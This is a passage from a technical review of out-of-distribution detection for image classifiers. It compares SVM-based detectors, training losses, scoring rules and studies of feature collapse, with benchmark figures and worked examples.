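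Training chooses the weights $a_i$ and the threshold $\rho$. Most weights end up at zero, and the detector keeps only the examples with nonzero weights, called *support vectors*. The setting $\nu$ is the maximum share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that become support vectors. With $\nu = 0.05$ and 50,000 training images, the detector stores at least 2,500 vectors.

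Suppose a detector with $\gamma = 0.5$ must accept two training points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0). By symmetry each gets a weight of 0.5, and the highest threshold that accepts both is 0.568. The point halfway between them scores 0.607 and is accepted, while (3, 0) scores 0.068 and is rejected. The score approaches zero far away in every direction, so the accepted region is bounded, unlike that of an ordinary SVM head.

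The result depends heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, the threshold falls to 0.500 and the halfway point scores only 0.135, so the accepted region splits in two. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines whether an input between two training points counts as familiar, and without unfamiliar examples there is little to guide that choice.

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) fits one-class SVMs at several layers of a trained network and picks the most suitable layer for each input. It uses several layers because early ones still represent textures and other low-level patterns that later ones may discard. The method, LA-OOD, trains without unfamiliar inputs and beat its competitors by a large margin on some datasets. Choosing between layers requires care because, if five layers each independently flagged 5% of familiar images, rejecting every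 image flagged by at least one layer would reject 23% of the familiar ones.

### An SVM that learns from known failures

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a linear two-class SVM to separate correctly classified images from faulty ones, using labelled examples of both. The faulty images were misclassified, corrupted, out-of-distribution or *adversarial* (deliberately altered slightly to cause an error). For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the SVM received the 2,048 features and the ten sorted softmax probabilities.

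With all the fault types combined, the SVM reached an AUROC of 96.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.5 for the MSP, and 93.1 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 88.6. (The paper's headline figures of 97.3 and 95.7 come from networks also trained on outlier images.) The features contain information missing from the top probability. Among CIFAR-10 images with a top probability above 0.99999, the MSP separated faulty from correct ones at about chance level, with an AUROC of 51.3, while the SVM reached 92.2.

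These tests used the same kinds of fault as the training, which a system in use can't count on. Gorbett and Blanchard therefore left out one kind at a time:

| Fault | AUROC when left out of training | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| Corrupted images | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Misclassified images | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial images (FGSM) | 82.2 | 83.0 |

The SVM scored 99.9 when its training data included FGSM, a simple adversarial attack. Without FGSM, it did no better than the MSP, which needs no training, and it did clearly worse on misclassified images. The MSP figures come from a separate experiment, so small differences mean little.

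They also found that a linear SVM could separate the fault types from one another, with AUROCs between 93.5 and 100, which helps to explain the drop. Each type occupies its own region of feature space, so a boundary learned from some types may miss another. A one-class SVM doesn't depend on which faults appear in training because it models only familiar data, but it also can't learn which deviations tend to cause errors. A supervised detector makes sense where the likely faults are known and recur, such as a particular camera defect.

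### When all the training images look alike

The standard benchmarks train on varied photographs, whereas many practical classifiers see only one kind of image, such as microscope slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained networks on eight such datasets. They left about a third of the classes out of each training set and used them as near-OOD data. For far-OOD data they used entirely different images, including digits, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. These are the AUROCs for an ordinary ResNet-50:

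| Training images | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis | Left-out classes, energy | Left-out classes, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 86.7 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Kidney tissue | 71.5 | 99.2 | 65.5 | 58.0 |
| Satellite images | 89.6 | 97.3 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Clothing | 96.1 | 98.5 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| Food | 75.5 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| Rocks | 68.0 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Yoga poses | 87.7 | 85.9 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
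| Waste items | 87.8 | 94.7 | 75.2 | 78.7 |

Mahalanobis distance detects far-OOD images better than energy on seven of the eight datasets, often by a wide margin. It loses this advantage on left-out classes, where energy does better on five datasets. The results for yoga poses vary too much with the choice of left-out classes for the two-point difference there to be meaningful.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weak far-OOD detection to *domain-sensitivity collapse*. Every image in a set of tissue slides has the same staining and texture, so these properties do not help distinguish the classes. Cross-entropy does not encourage the network to represent them, and weight decay discourages it. As a result, the features vary almost entirely in the few directions that separate the classes. A chest X-ray differs from a tissue slide mainly in the properties that the network no longer represents.

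They measure this with the *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. Equal variance in five directions and none elsewhere gives an effective rank of 5. For colon tissue, which had six training classes, the effective rank was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. On six of the eight datasets, it was close to the number of classes.

A small difference usually remains in the suppressed directions, and Mahalanobis distance can amplify it. Suppose familiar features have a variance of 0.0001 in one direction and an unfamiliar image deviates by 0.05. The deviation adds 0.05²/0.0001 = 25 to the image's squared distance but barely changes the energy, because the head gives that direction almost no weight. Implementations often add a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix has a stable inverse. A constant of 0.01 would cut the contribution from 25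 to about 0.25. Yang and colleagues use this effect to argue that the Mahalanobis detector must also fail once the collapse is severe enough.

Their results only partly support this account. Rocks and waste items, which have varied images and high effective ranks (308 and 79), serve as controls with little collapse. Yet rocks are among the hardest cases for both scores, while kidney tissue, with an effective rank of 5.3, has a nearly perfect Mahalanobis result. Collapse may contribute, but other differences must matter more. For instance, the rock network had only 1,245 training images and classified 67% of its test images correctly.

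The proposed remedy, *teacher-guided training*, borrows the missing information from a frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher. For each training image, it takes the teacher's features and removes the directions in which the class averages differ. What remains describes style, texture and other variation within classes. A small temporary head on the new network learns to predict this remainder $u$ from the network's own features, and the loss becomes

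$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \cos(g(h), u)),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $g$ is the temporary head and $\lambda = 1$. After training, both the teacher and the temporary head can go, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

On the ResNet-50, this raised average far-OOD AUROC from 91.2 to 95.6 for Mahalanobis distance, from 87.4 to 92.4 for nearest neighbours and from 81.7 to 85.4 for energy. It also raised the Mahalanobis result on left-out classes from 72.4 to 77.6. The effect depends on the score. On clothing, Mahalanobis distance improved slightly to 99.3, while energy fell from 96.1 to 84.8. A higher effective rank also doesn't guarantee better detection. For yoga poses, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged 31.7% of familiar images when catching 95% of far-OOD images, up from 30.2%.

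When the network being trained was itself a DINOv2 model, the teacher's guidance helped little, and the average for Mahalanobis distance rose only from 91.4 to 92.0. The choice of score still made a large difference on some datasets. With this teacher-guided DINOv2 network, far-OOD AUROC for rocks was 56.1 with energy and 78.3 with Mahalanobis distance, while for food it was 87.4 with energy and 86.4 with Mahalanobis distance.

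Applying Mahalanobis distance directly to the frozen teacher's features gave a far-OOD AUROC of 99.6, better than any of the trained networks. On left-out classes it reached only 62.3, since the teacher had not been trained to separate the classes in question. Running the teacher's detector alongside the classifier's own might therefore work better than teacher-guided training when a second network is practical, but Yang and colleagues do not report that combination.

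## Controlled comparisons of heads and training losses

Changing the head or training loss changes the features a network learns, so comparing heads or losses takes more care than comparing two detectors on one trained network. A fair comparison uses the same backbone (the architecture below the head), length of training, amount of tuning, and kind of tuning data. Tuning only one loss with out-of-distribution images gives it an advantage unrelated to its design.

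The scoring rule is harder to hold fixed, because using one score for every network can make a good method perform badly. IsoMax, for example, worked well with entropy and almost not at all with the smallest distance. Using the score that suits each loss avoids this, but the comparison then doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. Testing every loss with every score would separate them, and it would take little extra compute, since most scores need no further training.

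### Four losses on one architecture

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks with four losses on three of the OpenOOD training sets. They ran each combination five times, with 100 passes through the data per run for CIFAR and 90 for ImageNet-200. They chose the learning rates and other training settings by accuracy on held-out familiar images.

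The baseline was cross-entropy, with the MSP or the entropy as its score. OpenOOD's separate validation images decided between the two.

The *prototype loss* trains a squared-distance prototype head with a weak pull term. Such a head is equivalent to a linear one, so this network differs from the baseline mainly in the pull term and in its embedding of only 64 or 128 dimensions. Its OOD score is the MSP or the entropy, neither of which measures the distance to the nearest centre. The experiment therefore does not test the use of that distance as a warning sign, which is the main attraction of a prototype head.

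The *triplet loss* has no class scores. It takes an image (the anchor), another image of the same class and one of a different class, with feature vectors $h_a$, $h_p$ and $h_n$, and computes

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|h_a - h_p\|^2 - \|h_a - h_n\|^2 + 1\big).$$

If an image's squared distance is 0.5 to an image of its own class and 0.8 to an image of another class, the loss is 0.7. If the second squared distance is 2, the loss is zero and the triplet contributes no gradient. After training, an input gets the label of the nearest training image, and the distance to that image is its OOD score.

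The *average-precision loss* ranks images separately for each class. For the class "cat", it sorts the images by their cat score and computes, at each real cat, the share of images down to that point that are cats. If the order is cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, the shares are 1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.83, so the loss for this class is 0.17, and the full loss is the sum over all classes. A tiny change in a score rarely changes the order, so the loss has no useful gradient, and training instead uses an update computed from score differences. For detection, Genç and colleagues applied softmax to the class scores and used the entropy of the result.

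The table gives accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, averaged over the five runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |
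| Average precision | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |

On CIFAR-10, triplet loss has the best near-OOD result and average-precision loss has the best far-OOD result, but the two differ by less than the variation between runs. Both beat cross-entropy by about 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.3 on far-OOD images. This advantage disappears on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which have more classes. Cross-entropy leads near-OOD detection on both datasets. On far-OOD images, cross-entropy leads on ImageNet-200 and ties with triplet loss on CIFAR-100.

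Most of the differences between losses in the table are smaller than the difference between two studies that used the same loss. On the CIFAR-100 far-OOD test, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.8 with cross-entropy and the MSP. This is 2.7 points below the cross-entropy result from Genç and colleagues, who used entropy as the score and a different learning rate. Either change might explain the gap.

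Triplet loss is the clear exception, with accuracy on ImageNet-200 more than 18 points below that of cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues think that informative triplets become harder to form as the number of classes grows, because a random image from another class is usually already far enough from the anchor to give a loss of zero. They therefore looked for *semi-hard* negatives on the two larger datasets. These are images that are further from the anchor than its partner is, but by less than the margin.

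Same-class pairs also become scarcer as the number of classes grows. A random batch of 128 images contains about 810 such pairs for CIFAR-10 but only about 80 for CIFAR-100, while cross-entropy compares every training image with every class at every step. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because a random batch of 256 ImageNet-200 images contains about 160 pairs, more than for CIFAR-100, but the accuracy gap is wider. Slow training may contribute. The tuned learning rate on ImageNet-200 was 0.0009 for triplet loss and 0.08 for cross-entropy, and both trained for the same number of passes. The paper doesn't directly test any of these explanations.

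The choice of score also complicates the comparison. Genç and colleagues scored the triplet networks by distance to the nearest training image. This score also works on cross-entropy features, but they did not try it there, so triplet loss's small lead on CIFAR-10 could come from the score rather than the loss. They acknowledge this and describe their results as comparisons of pairings of a loss with a score. They also note that they used a single backbone, a modest search for settings and only AUROC, which doesn't show how many unfamiliar images get through at a strict threshold.

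### Crossing losses with scores

Wang and colleagues came closer to the full design by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods and applying the same scores to each. ARPL+CS is ARPL with generated "confusing samples" that stand in for unknown classes. Outlier Exposure adds real images from outside the training classes and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The table shows AUROC averaged over six OOD sets.

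| Training | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.41 | 94.38 | 94.53 | 97.21 |
| ARPL+CS | 93.07 | 95.05 | 95.18 | 94.41 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.57 | 98.58 | 98.57 | 89.84 |

Cross-entropy is slightly better than ARPL+CS with the MSP, but ARPL+CS is better with the maximum logit or energy. A paper that reported only one of these columns could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which one it reported. The ranking of all three changes in the last column, although Generalized ODIN is a special case because Hsu and colleagues designed it as a head to train with the network.

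The results also depend on the choice of test. On four open-set tests, where the unknown classes come from the same dataset or a very similar one, Generalized ODIN averaged 86.21 with cross-entropy, below plain MSP's 88.90. Hsu and colleagues saw the same weakness on DomainNet.

The advantages over cross-entropy did not hold on larger images. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks, with the maximum logit as the score, in ten tests that included ImageNet and collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The average AUROC was 82.71 for cross-entropy, 80.34 for ARPL+CS, and 78.88 or 71.51 for Outlier Exposure, depending on the source of the outlier images. Wang and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's success on CIFAR-10 largely to outlier images that resembled the test images.

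### Accuracy as a confounder

A new head or loss may come with a better training recipe, and better-trained classifiers often detect unknown classes better. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained cross-entropy, ARPL and ARPL+CS networks on the standard open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

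That figure overstates the link between accuracy and detection, because it combines datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to distinguish from digit classes left out of training, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. Combining such datasets would produce a high correlation even if accuracy had no influence on detection within any one of them.

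Vaze and colleagues avoid this problem in their ImageNet experiment, where they tested trained networks from several families on 1,000 unseen classes similar to the training classes and 1,000 less similar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the others. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pre-training data had included the "unseen" classes.

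Their explanation is calibration. Training with cross-entropy on unlimited data would produce perfectly calibrated probabilities, so a network that generalises better should be closer to that ideal and give low confidence on inputs it can't classify reliably. This argument has a gap, because calibration on familiar data doesn't constrain predictions on other classes. In the experiments of Padhy and colleagues, the best-calibrated head was the worst detector.

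Vaze and colleagues improved the cross-entropy baseline with longer training, stronger image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing (which makes the training targets slightly less certain). They also scored inputs by the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The improved baseline set new records on four of six open-set benchmarks. The same training changes also improved ARPL+CS, a specialised method, but the difference between it and the baseline was then negligible. Much of the earlier advantage of specialised methods evidently came from comparing them with poorly trained classifiers.

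Suppose that, among ordinary networks, each additional point of accuracy comes with 0.8 points of AUROC. If a new head raises both by 3 points, better ordinary training would be expected to give 2.4 of those AUROC points, so the head has added only 0.6. The comparison in *CASE* is open to this objection because its cross-entropy baseline is weak.

In later work by members of the same group, Wang and colleagues again found that more accurate networks detected OOD images better on small datasets, but they found the reverse on large ones. They compared training methods, whereas the ResNet result came from comparing architectures, so the two findings don't conflict. Two of their four set-ups at each scale were versions of Outlier Exposure, so the reversal may reflect that method more than accuracy.

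Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, is a cleaner counterexample. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Mixup raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%, but average OOD AUROC fell from 93.41 to 87.82 with the MSP and from 94.53 to 83.48 with energy. Results on the open-set tests hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that OOD detection worsened because sharing confidence between two classes lowers the largest activations, which both scores rely on.

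*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* summarises a larger experiment by Krumpl and colleagues that found a similar pattern. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation such as Mixup. Matching accuracy is therefore a useful control when comparing heads, but equally accurate networks can still differ widely in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs.

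### Why the best score changes with the network

*A Systematic Analysis* examines whether measurements of a network's features can predict which scores will work on that network. The main experiment applied 22 scores to two architectures, a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. It used four training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and Tiny ImageNet) and five random seeds.

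The VGG networks also varied in training method. ConfidNet trains a separate head to estimate confidence. DeVries and Taylor's method lets the network mix the true label into its prediction in exchange for a penalty, and Deep Gamblers adds an option to abstain. The study sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, and used rank tests to find which scores were statistically tied with the best.

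On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were most often among the winners for the near group. The winners for the far group were mainly scores that use the features, such as CTM, which compares the direction of the features with the class averages. On the transformer, no score won consistently for the near group. In the middle group, the error left after reconstructing the features from their main directions won on three of the four training sets. On both architectures, simple probability scores such as the MSP and GEN were best at telling correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images.

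The proposed explanation is that the networks differ in their degree of neural collapse. One of the study's eight measurements compares the class averages with the head's weight vectors and is zero when they line up. It averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the VGG networks and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the transformers, depending on the training set. The scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. Controlling for performance on familiar images lowered the correlations only to between 0.32 and 0.59, so accuracy doesn't account for the pattern. The comparison between architectures is less clear because the transformers had also been pre-trained.

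One test gave encouraging but limited results. A simple model learned from the VGG networks to shortlist scores using only the eight measurements, and then picked shortlists for ResNet-18 networks. The table shows the gap in AUGRC, an error measure that counts confident mistakes, between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. Smaller gaps are better.

| OOD group | CTM for every network | Random shortlist | Shortlist from measurements |
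|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The study's headline reduction of 55% to 80% comes from comparing the last column with the first. But the shortlists contained about eight scores, and the test counted only the best of them, so a user would still need a way to choose among the eight. Random lists of the same size already achieve much of the improvement. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

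### Adding more terms to the loss

Some methods supplement cross-entropy with losses meant to shape the features. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) tested four such losses on CIFAR-10 by removing them one at a time from a network with a cosine prototype head. One loss enforces a margin between the two most similar class centres, another reconstructs the centres, a third keeps the centres apart, and a contrastive loss draws images of the same class together.

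With all four, accuracy was 86.2% and AUROC 83.3. Removing any one of them left accuracy between 86.1% and 86.4% and AUROC between 82.6 and 83.6, and no difference was statistically significant. A shallower encoder below the head lowered accuracy to 84.6% but left AUROC at 83.3.

This is weaker evidence than the subtitle, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Auxiliary Losses for Calibrated Deep Learning*, implies. With only three runs per version, a difference has to be nearly two points to reach significance if AUROC varies between runs by about 0.8 points, as it did for the final model. Most of the differences between losses in the four-loss comparison would then have gone undetected. Removing one loss at a time also can't show whether the remaining losses made up for the missing one. The simplified model without any of the four scored 80.2 in the main comparison, three points below the version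 with all of them. However, the paper describes the "full" model inconsistently, and the two experiments may differ in other ways.

The main comparison does not meet the requirement of a shared backbone. VOLTA uses frozen features from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, while most of the ten competing methods trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. VOLTA's excellent calibration (an average gap of 0.010 between confidence and accuracy) may be partly due to those features. Even with them, it was not a leading detector. On CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was 80.2, compared with 85.6 for Mahalanobis distance and 84.2 for a network that averages predictions over random dropout.

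### Margin losses against cross-entropy

HEM and LogitNorm, which may work partly as a margin loss, detected unknown images better than cross-entropy in their proposers' tests. None of the alternatives that Genç and colleagues tried consistently beat cross-entropy, but they did not test HEM or LogitNorm. The results are compatible because the losses are different. HEM requires the correct logit to exceed the others for each image, whereas triplet loss requires distances between images to differ by a fixed amount.

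HEM lowered accuracy slightly and LogitNorm left it practically unchanged on CIFAR-10, so higher accuracy can't explain their reported gains. The margin alone can't explain HEM's gains either, because the plain hinge loss also has a margin and did no better than cross-entropy.

The choice of score explains part of LogitNorm's lead over cross-entropy. In the published CIFAR-10 results, LogitNorm's FPR95 is 34 points lower when both losses use the MSP, but 11 points lower when each uses the better of the MSP and energy. HEM's main results also use the MSP for both losses, so its lead might shrink in the same way.

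The effects of tuning and of the test sets are still conjecture. Tuning in the HEM study could have favoured either loss. A loss that gained 5 points on each of the study's four synthetic test sets and nothing on the other three would raise the average by 2.9 points without detecting any more unfamiliar objects. A direct test would train HEM, LogitNorm and cross-entropy on the same backbone, tune all three on familiar images only, and report every score separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

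## What no head can recover from the features

Most of the detectors compared so far, whatever their head, loss or score, rely on features learned to distinguish the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this limits detection in a way that no redesign of the head can fix. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, and a softmax score measures whether the label prediction is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

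Training a network only to distinguish cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. If a dog has some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

### When dogs have the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the unfamiliar images. The network classified 95% of the familiar images correctly, but in a two-dimensional plot of its features the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also trained a small network on cars and trucks. Its confidence on dogs was distributed like its confidence on trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

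A network with only two or three classes needs few features, so these are extreme cases. The larger test used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet classes outside those 1,000. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out features. The oracle still made errors on the difficult sets.

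A curved boundary might separate features that the oracle's linear one can't, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling these errors irreducible for any method based on the features. The oracle partly makes up for this limitation because it can learn to recognise the particular dataset it trained on, which is easier than recognising unfamiliar images in general.

### Choosing the right directions

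Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector may be unable to identify the directions that separate them. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the features of both kinds of input together. For each OOD set, they kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the choice did not transfer between OOD sets. On a small transformer, keeping the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist images.

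A simple calculation shows how much irrelevant directions can matter. Suppose the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar data. Unfamiliar inputs differ only in that one feature has mean 2. An informed detector is designed for the feature that changes and checks only for high values of it.

| Number of features | Mahalanobis AUROC | Informed detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
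| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 32 | about 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 512 | about 0.54 | 0.92 |

Each irrelevant feature adds random variation to the Mahalanobis distance but no information. With 512 features, the distance is nearly useless, even though the familiar and unfamiliar data differ as much as before. The informed detector can do worse when the next unfamiliar data differs in another way. If the mean shifts to −2 instead, its AUROC falls to 0.08, while the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs stay the same.

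Li and colleagues use the one-feature case to argue against density models. A Gaussian with a mean of 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, yet the ranking improves as the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, because then only high values look unlikely. They found a similar conflict in a ResNet-50's features. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with equal variances in all directions, the density model fit familiar images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. This result doesn't hold for every network or test. In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis distance did better on average than nearest neighbours, which weight all directions equally.

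Familiar data alone can still give some guidance. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM both use it to choose directions, though they improved little or not at all on plain Mahalanobis distance for the transformers in Li and colleagues' test. Müller and Hein's normalisation, which also needs no unfamiliar examples, improved detection on most networks. Part of the gap between current detectors and the informed choice may therefore be avoidable.

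### Uncertainty about the label

Logit-based scores can also mistake a familiar image for an unfamiliar one when it is hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are less certain about them than about other familiar images. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of around 0.6 when they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD. The scores can miss unfamiliar images too. Pictures of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the networks were about as confident on them as on familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

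Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The networks ranged from small ResNets to very large pre-trained transformers, so the average is better evidence of how common the problem is than of how well the best systems perform.

Li and colleagues report similar failures on text. They used the language model BART, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs written for image captions (the SNLI dataset), FPR95 was at least 95% for every logit score. This is weak evidence of failure because SNLI has the same three labels, so accepting its pairs may be correct. Questions paired with Wikipedia sentences are a better test because the task is different, and FPR95 on these was between 83% and 88%.

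### What the usual remedies achieve

*Hybrid scores* combine features and logits to detect images that either one alone would miss. Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simple sum of the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. Both improved detection of Textures images on many networks, but neither had a consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Hybrids can help where the two scores make different errors, as they seem to do on some far-OOD data. They can't help when an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, because the logits are computed from those features and so are also the same.

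*Outlier exposure* trains the network on sample outliers as well as familiar images. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\text{familiar images}) + \alpha\, L_{\text{uniform}}(\text{outliers}),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy, and $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is cross-entropy with equal target probabilities for all classes. With three classes, an outlier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a uniform loss of 1.41. The minimum is 1.10, which the network reaches when all three logits are equal.

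Outlier exposure can train the feature extractor to learn differences that don't matter for telling the familiar classes apart, which no post-hoc score can do. It worked well in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, and Li and colleagues found that it helped on most of their semantic-shift tests. The exception was MNIST, whose handwritten digits differ greatly from the natural images they used as outliers.

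Their main objection is that accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, both in blurred or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images and in photographs of the same classes from other datasets. This is a serious drawback if the classifier should handle such changes. But the experiment used one outlier set and one value of $\alpha$ (0.5), so the size of the drop may depend on those choices.

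Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained with labelled examples tend to outperform others, but need complete and relevant training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are too rare to provide a large and varied set of outliers. A translation system for a less widely spoken language has a similar problem.

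*An extra "unknown" class* addresses Li and colleagues' complaint most directly, because it trains the network to separate familiar inputs from other things. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

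Two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything unknown, so this test shows that coverage matters but not how well the method can work. Rashid and colleagues' extra class greatly improved detection with a far larger set of additional images. The method makes most sense when the examples resemble what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar scene may be different.

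*Ensembles and Bayesian methods* measure uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose one network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each class, the same as if both had answered 0.5. But the networks disagree only in the first case, and this disagreement can partly distinguish an unfamiliar image from one whose label is ambiguous.

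Li and colleagues reply that the disagreement should disappear as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They showed this with a Bayesian linear layer on fixed ResNet-18 features, using airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As the training set grew, uncertainty about the weights shrank and detection performance approached that of an ordinary single network.

The argument applies best to a simple model like this, because enough familiar data determines all of its few weights. A more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process, can remain uncertain far from its training features, however many examples it has elsewhere. Ensembles also help in practice, where datasets are finite, as they did in the DUQ experiments of van Amersfoort and colleagues. But no uncertainty estimate computed from the features can separate inputs that have the same features.

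*Larger models and more pre-training data* improve the features themselves. Li and colleagues found that replacing a ResNet-50 with ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 network they tested, lowered the MSP's FPR95 from 77.4% to 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD and from 66.2% to 48.0% on Textures. The maximum logit's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell further, from 80.4% to 44.8%. But scale helps only slowly on difficult images. Even with ViT-G/14's features, the linear oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect, and existing detectors were well below the oracle.

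Some of the benefit of pre-training comes from having seen similar images before. In a comparison of 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. Such pre-training is useful in practice if its data covers what the system will encounter, but the benchmark then no longer tests how the network responds to something new. General features are also not enough for fine distinctions. The frozen DINOv2 teacher used by Yang and colleagues did poorly on classes held out from the training domain.

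### Separable once the examples are known

*Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space* (Cha and Lee, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that a linear classifier could separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images almost perfectly. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was between 0.9996 and 0.9998. In small two-dimensional problems, the separation became clearer as the number of features increased from 16 to 256.

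This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results, because house numbers are much easier to separate from CIFAR photographs than ImageNet-OOD is from ImageNet. More importantly, the linear classifier learned its boundary from labelled examples of both kinds, whereas a deployed detector has to set its boundary before the unfamiliar examples arrive.

Waiting for a single input and then checking whether a boundary can separate it from the training features doesn't help much either. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 513 points in any way. A new photograph of a familiar cat is therefore usually separable from the stored features of a few hundred cats, just as a photograph of an unfamiliar animal is. Cha and Lee acknowledge that separability alone doesn't convey uncertainty.

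Their detector instead measures how wide the separation is. For each input, it takes 300 training features from the predicted class and fits a support vector machine that separates the input from all of them. The margin is half the distance from the input to the smallest convex region containing the 300 features, so it is in effect another distance score. The detector needs no unfamiliar examples. On near-OOD images for three ImageNet networks, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77, or 0.74 to 0.78 when they also divided by the largest logit. These results are competitive, but far below the 0.9996 reached with labelled examples on an easier test.

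### A trained class left among the familiar data

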